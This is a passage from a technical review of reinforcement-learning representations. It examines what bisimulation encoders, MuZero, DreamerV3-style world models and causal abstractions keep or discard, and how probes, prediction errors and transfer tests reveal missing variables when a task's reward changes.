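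Part of this advantage comes from the frozen encoder's simple output. Each latent state identifies one of 100 groups, so the linear layer amounts to a table with 100 rows, while both baselines had to adjust a large image network. An encoder that kept all three digits would give a table with 1,000 rows. Comparing the two encoders would show how much the agent gains from discarding the right-hand digit and how much from not having to learn to read images.

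Surprisingly, the advantage was largest on the third lock. Lehnert and colleagues explain that the agent first learned to turn the middle dial, which its encoder still allowed it to see, to 9. It then turned the right dial repeatedly until the reward arrived. It didn't need to know the right digit, because the best action was the same for every value of that digit. The old task of reaching the top row of a grid from any cell has the same structure. Starting the Q-values near zero also helped, because the agent kept repeating an action as soon as it looked promising, which happened to be the correct strategy.

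The encoder was therefore missing a relevant variable, yet the test still counted as a success. A small change to the lock would expose the omission. Suppose the agent must press a button to open the lock, which ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the right dial shows 9 and -1 otherwise. If the right dial starts at a random digit, an agent that can see it turns it to 9 and presses. An agent with the frozen encoder can't see the dial, so it would be right one time in ten, however many turns it made first. Pressing would earn it $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ on average, so it would do best never to press. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are possible and that an agent facing one would have to learn again from scratch.

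### New levels and new tasks for MuZero

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on new game levels and on tasks with new rewards. MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and actions. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, the agent trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new levels with different maps and backgrounds but the same reward rules. In Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, the agent trained on either 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted tasks with new rewards.

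They also added three losses that don't depend on the reward. The first trained the network to reconstruct the image, the second was a contrastive loss, and the third, the self-predictive loss, trained the network to predict its own future latent states. If MuZero transfers badly because its model retains too little, these losses should help, since each trains the model to retain more.

| Agent | Procgen, new levels (score) | New tasks after 10 tasks | New tasks after 45 tasks | Fine-tuned, after 10 tasks | Fine-tuned, after 45 tasks |
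|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% | 80.1% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% | 94.1% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% | 97.5% | 81.7% |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 | 17.8% | 16.0% | 51.3% | 77.2% |

The Procgen scores are scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible, and the percentages are success rates. On new levels, every added loss raised the score, the self-predictive loss by 28 per cent. On new tasks without further training, the contrastive and self-predictive losses lowered the success rate, and reconstruction left it almost unchanged. Most of these figures are medians of three runs, and some are medians of two, so differences of a point or two mean little.

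Two of the added losses made MuZero worse at the tasks it trained on, which probably explains some of the decline on new tasks. After training on 10 tasks, plain MuZero succeeded on them 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for MuZero with the contrastive loss and 82.5 per cent with the self-predictive loss. Adding reconstruction hardly changed success on the training tasks and brought no clear gain on new ones.

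Neither column of results isolates the encoder's effect, however. Without further training, the agent meets the new task with a policy, a value function and a reward predictor that all come from the old tasks. It has to infer the new reward from its last 15 observations and the rewards it has received. Even if its encoder captured everything in the scene, the agent could still fail by choosing the wrong actions. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole network for 10 million frames, a fifth as many as the original training, so the agent had time to relearn whatever it had lost. Agents that started from the old weights did learn faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues call weak positive transfer.

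They offer four possible reasons why it was weak:

- The training data came from behaviour suited to the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere.
- Because the old rewards shaped the model, it may over-represent the features that they depended on.
- The agent still has to discover the new reward by exploring, however good its model is.
- Fifteen frames may be too short a memory to infer the task.

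Only the second reason concerns reward-shaped abstraction, and the reconstruction results are some evidence against it being the main cause. Training a model to reproduce the image as well should encourage it to retain features that the old rewards did not depend on, yet this changed its success on new tasks without further training by less than two points. The third reason fits the results of two older methods that learn how to adapt to new tasks. Given a few attempts at each new task, they succeeded 32 to 40 per cent of the time, though they had trained for about eight times as many steps and received the robot's state directly instead of images.

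Retaining more of the image did not always help on Procgen either. Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on MuZero's latent states without letting the decoder's training change those states. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the decoder could recover the character's position precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. Adding the reconstruction loss let the model predict the position over several steps, but the score on new levels was 0.24 with or without it. A latent state can thus contain a variable in a form that the rest of the agent doesn't use well. The contrastive and self-predictive losses both raised the Chaser score to 0.89. In Climber, reconstruction raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76.

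A milder change of reward caused little difficulty. In another part of Meta-World, agents learned to reach, push or pick up an object with varying goal positions, and were then tested on new positions. MuZero succeeded every time, and Q-learning at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The new rewards depended on the same variables as the old ones, and the goal had already varied during training. The agents also received the robot's state directly, so they did not have to extract the relevant variables from images.

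### When rewards are rare

The walker earns some reward at almost every step, so the bisimulation loss has many reward differences to use. When rewards are rare, most pairs of moments both have zero reward, and the target shrinks to $\gamma W_2$. If every pair is like this and $D$ is the largest distance between any two latent states, then no target exceeds about $0.99D$, as long as the predictions have equal spread. Fitting the targets reduces the largest distance by at least 1 per cent, which makes the next targets smaller again. After 500 such rounds, less than 1 per cent of the original distance is left. The other two losses don't prevent this, since a constant latent state satisfies them too.

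An occasional reward prevents a complete collapse, but it leaves some distances tiny. Take again a reward of 1 behind ten successive choices between two moves, and let every wrong move lead to a dead end. For a policy that chooses at random, the on-policy distance between the dead end and a state with $k$ choices left is

$$d_k=\left(\frac{0.99}{2}\right)^k.$$

The distance is 0.495 with one choice left and about 0.0009 with ten. A network whose typical error is 0.01 could distinguish the last few states before the reward but not the first few. Once the policy has learned the right moves, the factor of 1/2 disappears and the distance with ten choices left grows about a thousandfold, to 0.90. The original bisimulation metric, which takes the maximum over actions, would give 0.90 from the start.

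So the scale of the representation depends on how well the policy is doing, and the distinctions the encoder keeps depend on when training stops. If the encoder is frozen while the agent still reaches the reward rarely and by chance, it represents only the states near that reward in any detail. It could work for a new reward placed near the old one. But if the new reward were behind a side door after the second choice, the encoder would have merged the states in which the agent has to decide whether to turn off towards it.

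Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong analysed this failure in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021). To remedy it, they limit the size of the latent states to a bound set by the range of the rewards, and they add intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates itself and which vary even where the task reward does not. They also train the encoder on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the agent's action from the states before and after it.

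Of the remedy's three parts, inverse dynamics helps most after the reward changes, because it doesn't depend on the reward. An encoder that must reveal whether the robot has just pushed door B has to represent something about door B, so inverse dynamics can separate states that the encoder had merged. A limit on size stabilises training, but rescaling can't separate merged states.

The limit on size does help with the original task. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested Deep Bisimulation for Control with and without it, leaving out the intrinsic rewards and inverse dynamics. On a running task with noisy numerical observations and a maximum score of 1,000, the method scored 24 without the limit and 629 with it.

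### What bisimulation benchmarks vary

That comparison comes from the largest study of such methods so far. Luo and colleagues tested five methods that learn behavioural distances between states, along with two baselines that do not: DeepMDP and SAC, the standard algorithm on which all the others were built. The tests cover 370 combinations of task and noise:

| Tasks | Combinations | What varies |
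|---|---|---|
| 20 with numerical observations | 200 | Strength or amount of random noise |
| 6 with numerical observations | 30 | Strength of noise mixed into the robot's state |
| 14 with images | 84 | Six types of background, the same in training and testing |
| 14 with images | 56 | Four types of background, with new examples in testing |

None of them changes the reward between training and testing. Even the last row, which Luo and colleagues call out-of-distribution, by definition keeps the reward and the robot's dynamics the same and changes the noise. Most earlier work on these methods used the same kind of test, with new background videos. So when a paper reports that a bisimulation encoder generalises, this usually means the encoder still works when irrelevant things look different. A new reward may instead require behaviour to depend on something that was previously irrelevant.

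The study still has a bearing on reuse, because it measures how thoroughly trained encoders discard the noise. For each observation, Luo and colleagues construct others with the same robot state but different noise, and call the average latent distance between them Pos. The average distance between random pairs of observations is Neg. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}},$$

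which is 1 for an encoder that discards the noise completely and 0 for one that separates noisy copies of the same state as widely as it separates random states.

A second encoder, trained on the metric loss alone with data from an ordinary SAC agent, removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally brought no improvement. Deep Bisimulation for Control had the lowest returns in the main comparison, and the two baselines that learn no metric did well. The greyscale videos that most earlier papers used as distractors were hardly more difficult than a plain background.

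These findings weaken the original case for the method and make the walker test harder to interpret. The method's theory describes an encoder that has reached the exact bisimulation distances, but the encoders in the 2025 study fell well short of that. A frozen encoder may succeed on a new reward because the theory is right about which variables the encoder keeps, or because training never finished removing the others. The rewards for standing and running can't separate these explanations, since both predict success.

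Network details also strongly affect scores. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output and is standard practice, raised Deep Bisimulation for Control's score on the running task from 24 to 343 and DeepMDP's from 348 to 776. A comparison of how well two encoders work after a change of reward needs to hold such details constant, because otherwise a difference might come from the normalisation rather than the loss.

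An encoder with a high denoising factor may still retain recoverable noise unless the factor is exactly 1. If Neg is 1.9 and Pos is 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.9, but noisy copies of a state are still 0.1 apart, and a new network on top of the encoder might learn to magnify that difference.

The measure also can't detect the loss of information about door B. Luo and colleagues define noise as something that changes independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward, as a background video does. The robot can move door B, so its angle isn't noise in this sense and has to count as part of the robot's task state. Both observations in a Pos pair therefore show door B at the same angle. An encoder that discarded the door completely could still have a denoising factor of 1, as long as it also discarded the background and kept enough other information to tell random observations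 apart.

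## Measurements of what trained models keep

Researchers can look for variables directly in a trained model's latent states, because a score on a new reward doesn't identify which ones the encoder kept or lost. They can also check whether the model's predictions are accurate enough to plan with.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small predictor that tries to read one variable from the latent state. To test for door B, a researcher would freeze the trained encoder, run it on a few thousand images, and record each latent state together with the door's true angle. The researcher would fit the probe to some of these pairs and test it on the others. The usual score is

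$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the variable}}.$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the true values from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the door's angle typically lies 30 degrees from its average and the probe is typically wrong by 15 degrees, $R^2$ is $1-15^2/30^2=0.75$.

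A high score shows that the probe can read the variable from the latent state, but Anand and colleagues' results on Chaser showed that the agent may not use it.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the latent state contains. Most probes are linear, so they predict a variable from a weighted sum of the state's components. If a latent state contains two independent random bits, a linear probe for whether they are equal scores 0, although the two bits determine the answer. A probe can also score poorly because it overfits its training data. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, found that an ordinary linear fit to a latent state of 768 numbers gave strongly negative scores for some variables. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is the usual remedy.

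Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that drew the game screen from the latent state. The decoded Breakout screens often had no ball in them. Yet the agent averaged 359 points a game, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The latent state almost certainly contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder had not learned to draw. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error.

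### One target and four coordinates

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026), a second paper by the same researcher, reports the most direct measurements so far of how much information a single reward puts into a latent state. It is a single-author preprint, and all its environments are synthetic, so the experimenter knows exactly which variables a complete model would need.

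The main environment has four such variables, or coordinates, which change slowly over time. A fixed formula turns them into part of a 64 × 64 image, alongside a distractor that varies much more than they do. A linear probe fitted to the images recovers the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if they are missing from the latent state, the cause is the training and not the images.

The model follows DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. Its state consists of a recurrent memory and a vector of random variables that encodes the current situation. Vakalis let the network that predicts the task's target read only this vector. When the network could also read the memory, it used information from there, and the vector continued to fill with information about the distractor. The results below therefore describe only the vector,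 under a restriction that forces target prediction to influence what the vector encodes.

Vakalis first trained the model to predict a scalar value target, a fixed weighted sum of the four coordinates. A probe for all four coordinates then reached an $R^2$ of only 0.099. The model had learned the weighted sum much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.487. If the four coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts, knowing any weighted sum of them perfectly explains a quarter of their total variance. Knowing it with an $R^2$ of 0.487 should therefore explain about 0.12 of that variance, close to the measured 0.099. The model seems to have learned part of the weighted sum and very little else about the coordinates.

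When the model had to predict all four coordinates, the score rose to 0.765. Vakalis notes that the two runs also differed in how the model encoded its targets and in the form of the prediction network, so the comparison can't establish what caused the rise. A further experiment kept both the same and changed only the number of independent targets.

| Independent targets | Coordinates recovered | $R^2$ for all four, using the value network |
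|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

A coordinate counted as recovered if its score exceeded a threshold based on two baselines, a model trained only to reconstruct images and a model trained on the same data with targets shuffled across images. A separate prediction network and the value network gave the same counts. These counts hold for the average of three runs, but not for every run. In one run of the value network with two targets, a third coordinate also exceeded some versions of the threshold.

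Vakalis calls the number of independent targets the supervision rank. If $L$ is the list of coordinates, $\Sigma_L$ its covariance matrix, and each column of $U$ holds the weights that define one target, then

$$r_{\text{sup}}=\operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top\Sigma_L U\big).$$

Supervision rank counts the things a model has to predict, leaving out any that follow from the others. A model that predicts $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_1+L_2$ has three outputs but a supervision rank of 2, because the third output follows from the first two. In the driving example, a model that predicts only the total reward has one target. A model that predicts progress, collision force and steering separately could have three, even if its training adds the three errors into a single loss.

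Adding targets also increased the total value loss, so the extra coordinates might have come from the larger loss. Vakalis tested this by weighting a single target more heavily, and the model still recovered only one coordinate. By the same logic, making the reward for door A ten times larger would not give the robot's model any information about door B.

This agrees with the proofs about value equivalence, in which each extra value function narrows the range of acceptable models. A scalar reward supplies exactly one piece of information when it is a weighted sum of its variables, but a reward that depends on them in a more complicated way can require the model to keep several of them. For example, a reward for opening door A only while door B is shut is a single number, but a model must track both doors to predict it.

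### When reconstruction supplies the rest

Another of Vakalis's experiments gave the opposite result. It used a control task in which every observation directly showed all four coordinates, and a small network could recover them from a single frame with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. Vakalis trained one model only to reconstruct observations, one to predict a scalar value as well, and one to predict a full family of values. All three kept all four coordinates. In every matched pair of runs, the agent using the scalar-value model earned at least 90 per cent of the return earned by the agent using the full-family model.

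A scalar reward therefore doesn't force a model to discard anything. The supervision rank limits only what the reward adds, and in this task reconstruction had already supplied everything. A world model that reconstructs an agent's camera images may well encode the angle of door B, even though the agent's reward has never depended on that angle.

However, a model may lose a variable even when it is visible in the images. In the environment with the distractor, the images also contained the four coordinates and the model also learned to reconstruct them, but the distractor dominated the reconstruction. Other variables that account for little of the reconstruction error could be lost in the same way, such as the ball in Breakout or a small light that shows whether a door is locked. The two environments also differ in other respects, so comparing them doesn't show how strong a distractor has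 to be before the model loses a coordinate.

Vakalis hid a variable in a fluctuating signal, as the degree to which each value depended on the one before, so no single frame revealed it. Multiplying successive values recovered it from the inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.81, but no probe found it in a model trained only to predict its next input. Knowing the variable would have lowered that model's total prediction error by only about 0.3 per cent. When Vakalis added the variable as a prediction target, one run learned it, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 in the latent state. The other run memorised its training data until Vakalis increased the weight on the new target tenfold. Increasing a target's weight can thus help a model learn it, but can't make up for a missing target.

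Two models trained with the same design and data may keep different information, so a probe result from one may not hold for the other. In a separate experiment near the threshold where a variable became readable, 9 of 20 training runs crossed that threshold.

### A model designed to discard

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing whatever a task doesn't need from a world model's state. The method learns a mask over a DreamerV3 latent state, with a number between 0 and 1 for each component. Training favours masks that keep the reward predictable while using as few components as possible, and the policy receives only the masked state. The agent collects its data through purposeful experiments, such as lifting two cubes of different weights.

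They probed the model in a simulated scene with a robot gripper and three cubes. The table also gives scores for the same model trained on random exploration and for DINO-WM, a world model that uses features from a pretrained vision network.

| Variable | Task-sufficient model | Same model, random exploration | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
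| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Gripper orientation | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Gripper openness | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Cube size | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The model built to drop irrelevant detail scores almost nothing on cube size, while the general-purpose vision features score 0.76. The model appears to have discarded size, but the reward may not be the reason. Feng and colleagues trained on scenes that varied the cubes' mass, friction and orientation one at a time, and they don't list size among the properties they varied. If size never varied in training, the model had no reason to encode it, whatever the reward.

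The random-exploration column supports this reading. Changing only how the agent gathered its data reduced the score for mass from 0.96 to 0.03. A robot that never lifts a cube has little evidence of what the cube weighs. The measurements therefore reflect the agent's experience at least as much as the reward's effect on which variables the model keeps.

A robot can't stack cubes without closing and opening its gripper, so the score of 0.21 for gripper openness doesn't mean the variable is irrelevant to the task. Feng and colleagues say that the signal is present in the data but too fine for their training method to pick up. Their main text calls the probes linear, but the appendix describes two-layer networks, each of which reads only the latent components matched to its variable. Information about openness or size in other components would not have raised their scores.

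Feng and colleagues tested transfer separately and got good results on new tasks such as opening a door or pushing a coffee cup. Their method keeps training the encoder on each new task, so these results can't show what the old latent state was missing. None of the tasks required the robot to choose a cube by its size. To test directly whether the low probe score matters, one could freeze the masked state and learn a reward for putting the largest cube at the bottom of the stack.

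### Which states a network treats as alike

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, measured how similar a network's internal vectors are for different pairs of states. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require a named variable. They trained two agents on the same maze, presented as images. One used DQN, a value-based method, and the other used PPO, which trains the policy directly and learns a value function alongside it. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

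DQN gave similar vectors to states that were equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, such as matching points in mirror-image branches. PPO gave similar vectors to states with the same best action. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent under the symmetry. A third agent, which learned values but collected its data as PPO did, grouped states as DQN did. This suggests that the difference came from what the agents learned to predict rather than how they gathered data.

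PPO's grouping resembles the coarsest of Li, Walsh and Littman's five types. If the network merged the grouped states completely, it would fail under a new reward that required different actions in them. But their vectors are only similar, so a new output layer might still tell them apart. DQN's grouping looks safer because it follows the structure of the maze, but grouping by value alone would produce the same pattern because, as Halvagal and colleagues note, symmetric states in this maze also have similar values.

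They also moved agents between three Atari games, replacing the output layers and continuing to train the rest. Earlier training on another game generally helped DQN over the first 20 million steps, but mostly had no effect on PPO or made it worse. They describe this as a correlation, and nobody has yet trained PPO to encode the symmetries and checked whether it then transfers better.

### How accurate MuZero's predictions are

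An agent that plans needs more than an accurate description of the present. Its model must also predict what will follow from actions it might take. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He and colleagues measured this for 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards $r$ with the rewards $u$ that the model predicted from the starting image:

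$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\Big|.$$

The errors for the policy that had collected the training data were close to zero over a few steps and grew with the horizon, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Some growth is unavoidable because a longer sum contains more predictions. If each predicted reward is 0.01 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the error is 0.01 after one step and about 0.096 after ten. Errors in the predicted latent state can add to this, since the model predicts each latent state from the previous one. Whatever their source, the errors show that MuZero's model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its training data.

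He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at different stages of training.

A sensible agent would never choose many of those sequences, so a further test used the agent's own policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

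These errors limit planning. MuZero's search normally relies on the policy network to suggest promising actions. He and colleagues instead gave all actions equal weight and estimated the value of later states by random play inside the model. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's suggestions, the search visited sequences that the model predicts more accurately. It then improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the same search with a perfect simulator. In Breakout it did not improve on the policy network.

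This suggests that giving such an agent a new goal without further training would work poorly. Suppose the robot was trained to reach door A and its owner supplies a new reward for door B. The old policy network will still steer the search towards door A. Without that network, the search will try moves that the robot rarely made, where the model's predictions are worst. He and colleagues never changed the reward, though, so this is an inference from their results. Their measure also combines errors in the predicted situation with errors in the reward predictor, which the owner would replace. The predicted situation might be right even where the old reward prediction was wrong.

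### Errors inside the imagined future

Decoded images can help separate these two kinds of error. Guei and colleagues had MuZero predict up to 20 steps ahead, decoded the predictions into images, and compared them with the real screens. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for several steps and then blurred. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred sooner, and accuracy fell sharply beyond five steps, the length of the predictions in training. Decoded images were also less accurate for screens from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered. Guei and colleagues find that MuZero can still play well because its search corrects for many of these errors, although very large searches lowered its performance.

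Their models differ from ordinary MuZero in that the decoder's training also shaped the latent states. For the Atari games, they gave this training a heavy weight and added a loss that aligned predicted states with encoded ones. The decoded images therefore show what a model can keep when it is trained to reconstruct the screen, and are weak evidence about a model trained only on rewards, values and policies.

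Latent states can be compared directly, without a decoder. In the *Operator-on-F* paper, Vakalis tested five sizes of TD-MPC2, another model that plans in latent space, on a running task. Vakalis ran each model five steps ahead and compared its predicted latent state with the encoding of the real later observation.

| Parameters | Return | Reward error | Error in value update | Latent prediction error |
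|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.042 | 2.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.028 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.053 | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.031 | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 0.091 | 6.73 | 2.62 |

The model that earned the most had the smallest latent prediction error, but not the smallest reward error. Across all five sizes, ranking the models by latent prediction error gave almost the same order as ranking them by return. This evidence is modest because it comes from five models on one task, and all of them did badly on a scale that runs to 1,000. The largest model was the worst on every measure, so an ordinary check of its rewards or values would also have singled it out. Vakalis reports that those checks also rank the models by return once each error is divided by the natural spread of the quantity it measures.

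The method can also miss omitted variables, because it compares a predicted latent state with an encoded one. If the encoder leaves out door B, the two states can still agree perfectly.

### What each test can detect

Three possible faults in the robot's model show how the tests complement each other. The second column covers a probe for door B's angle, and the third covers value errors under the old reward for door A.

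| Fault | Probe of the current state | Value error for door A | Latent prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder omits door B | Fails | Can be zero | Can be zero |
| The encoder records door B, but the model doesn't predict that pushing moves it | Succeeds | Can be zero | High when the robot pushes door B |
| The model is accurate only on familiar routes to door A | Succeeds | High on unfamiliar routes | High on unfamiliar routes |

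A probe measures what can be decoded from the latent state, and a value-prediction test measures whether the model is reliable enough to plan for the old reward. Only the first fault is an omission in the encoder, but any of the three could prevent the robot from opening door B. Even without these faults, the robot could still fail if its search was too short to reach the door.

A transfer test would measure the failure itself. A researcher would freeze the encoder and the transition model, fit a new reward predictor for door B, and let the robot plan. Repeating the search with a perfect simulator, as in the experiments on MuZero, would show how much of any failure came from the model. Vakalis, Guei and colleagues, and He and colleagues never gave a trained model a new reward. Feng and colleagues and Halvagal and colleagues tried new tasks, but did not freeze the encoders.

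## Comparisons with representations learned without a single reward

If an agent's only training signal is the reward for opening door A, nothing in training pushes its encoder to keep information about door B. Researchers have therefore tried other signals: which variables affect which, which action the agent has just taken, how to reach any goal, or many rewards at once. Encoders trained on these signals also discard information, though what they discard differs by signal, and few studies have changed the reward to find out what is missing.

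### Learning which variables affect which

Causal Dynamics Learning, the method that Wang and colleagues illustrate with the two doors and the clock, uses no reward to decide what to keep. It starts from a list of variables. For every pair, it tests whether the current value of variable $i$ helps to predict the next value of variable $j$ when the action and all the other variables are already known. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

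$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,\,s_t\setminus s^i_t)}\right].$$

The numerator is the probability of what happened under a model given all the information. The denominator is the probability of the same outcome under a model that isn't given variable $i$. If hiding the variable halves the probability, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. This is well above a typical threshold of 0.02, so the method records that $j$ depends on $i$. Hiding door B doesn't change predictions about door A, so the logarithm for that pair is zero.

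The method then sorts the variables by these dependencies. A variable is controllable if the agent's actions affect it, directly or through other variables. It is action-relevant if the agent can't change it but it influences something controllable. The abstraction keeps both kinds and drops the rest. In a simulated scene with a robot arm at a table, the correct sorting is:

| Variables | Relation to the robot's actions | Kept? |
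|---|---|---|
| Arm, gripper, movable cube | The robot can change them | Yes |
| Fixed cube, randomly drifting cube | They can block the arm or the movable cube | Yes |
| Three drifting markers | None | No |

All controllable variables stay, whatever the current task, because a later task might reward any of them.

The robot explored this scene without a task. It received an internal reward for transitions that a model using every variable predicted better than the causal model did, since these suggest that the causal model is missing a dependency. The resulting graph was correct on 90.2 per cent of the 552 possible dependencies, with about 54 mistakes. Choosing skills at random gave 89.1 per cent. Rewarding any prediction error gave 88.9 per cent, partly because the robot kept repeating whatever had the most random outcome.

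Wang and colleagues then froze the dynamics model and gave the robot new tasks, such as lifting the movable cube or stacking it on the fixed one. The robot learned only a predictor of the new reward and planned with the old model, so this was frozen transfer. It learned faster than robots whose models predicted every variable from all the others, and it coped better with unfamiliar states. But neither kind of model used a reward to choose its variables, so these experiments don't show that causal abstractions transfer better than bisimulation. That claim rests on the argument about door B.

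The abstraction works for the stacking task only because the target, a fixed cube, can get in the robot's way and is therefore included. If the task had been to put the movable cube on one of the markers, the abstraction would have omitted the target. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by having whoever sets the task supply any extra variables, such as a goal position.

They accept that their method, Causal Dynamics Learning, would fail if the reward involved the clock. They point out that only an abstraction that drops nothing can serve every possible reward, and they expect rewards based on action-irrelevant variables to be relatively uncommon. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in a follow-up from the same group, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. A self-driving car can't affect a traffic light, so Causal Dynamics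 Learning would drop the light, and the car couldn't obey it.

### Against abstractions built from a reward

The 2024 study includes two earlier reward-based methods for comparison, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) and Denoised MDP. Both try to separate the part of the state that matters for the reward from the part that doesn't. The researchers tested them on two block tasks, a tool-use task and two simulated running robots, after adding 40 useless variables to each state. Half of these variables responded to the robot's actions and half were random noise.

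The two reward-based methods, TIA and Denoised MDP, failed to learn the block tasks (Pick and Stack), while Causal Dynamics Learning succeeded. On Stack, TIA kept almost everything and Denoised MDP dropped almost everything. The study attributes the failures mostly to the methods' assumption that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the state change independently, rather than to the reward itself. The assumption fails here because the gripper can move any loose block, including those that don't matter to the task. Both methods built a new abstraction for each task, so the study never tested their abstractions under a different reward.

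On Stack, Causal Dynamics Learning kept two loose blocks that the task didn't involve, along with the useless variables that responded to the robot's actions. Its success rate fell when the researchers replaced every irrelevant variable with random values. A policy may come to rely on irrelevant details it observes in training, such as door B being shut while it learns to open door A.

The study's own method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling, avoids choosing between the two kinds of abstraction. It learns one causal dynamics model for all tasks, then runs the same dependence test on each task's reward. The policy for a task receives only the variables that affect its reward and the variables that influence those. For the door A task, this leaves door B out of the policy's input but keeps it in the dynamics model. When the reward moves to door B, the agent selects a new set of variables and trains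 a new policy. If a reward depended on the traffic light, the light would return to the policy's input in the same way.

Because the method keeps whole variables, it would keep both bits in the two-bit world, where the coarsest bisimulation keeps only parity. It did best or close to best on all five tasks, and randomizing the irrelevant variables barely affected it. But errors in the graph can spread to the list of variables derived from it. With an older kind of dynamics model, the graph of the block scene was 87.5 per cent accurate, but the list for Pick was only 53.2 per cent accurate. A better model raised these figures to 90.5 and 95.7 per cent. A single false dependency can bring in an irrelevant variable and everything that influences it, which may be why a three-point gain in the graph's accuracy improved the list's accuracy so much.

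Both causal methods need a list of variables to start from. Neither paper applies its method to camera images, and both leave that to future work.

### Predicting the agent's own actions

Inverse dynamics works with images. Ducks on a pond behind the robot don't help predict the robot's actions, so the encoder can drop them.

In the two-bit world, this signal preserves the information that bisimulation discards. The actions are to stay, flip both bits or flip the first bit. Parity alone doesn't distinguish staying from flipping both bits, and the first bit alone doesn't distinguish flipping both from flipping the first. Merging any two of the four states makes some transition ambiguous, so an encoder with the lowest possible error must represent all four separately. Switching to the new reward for the first bit would then cause no loss.

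Inverse dynamics can also drop things the agent controls, which Efroni and colleagues call over-abstraction. Suppose the camera can see the robot's arm. An encoder that keeps only the arm's posture can identify a push, so training doesn't require it to record what the push did to door B.

Their own algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, closes this gap by predicting whole sequences of actions. It works forward one time step at a time:

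1. It extends each stored sequence by every possible action.
2. It follows the extended sequences, chosen at random, and records the image at the end of each run.
3. It trains a classifier to identify the sequence from the final image.
4. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, it deletes one, because both must have led to the same controllable state.

Suppose one sequence pushes door B and then returns the arm to its starting position, while another leaves the door alone. The arm looks the same at the end of both, so only the state of the door distinguishes them. The guarantee requires the controllable part of the world to be almost deterministic, but requires nothing of the rest.

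The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of controllable states and doesn't depend directly on the number of uncontrollable ones. In the room with two doors and a clock, if an algorithm with the same quadratic growth counted each of the 12 hours separately, it would need 144 times as many samples. Treating all 12 hours alike avoids those extra samples, but it also means the encoder would fail on a reward for opening door A at one o'clock.

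The stored sequences would still be useful for that reward. Efroni and colleagues prove that they reach every state of the room, clock included, about as reliably as any policy could. An agent could therefore replay them, collect new images and train an encoder that records the time, which the original encoder does not.

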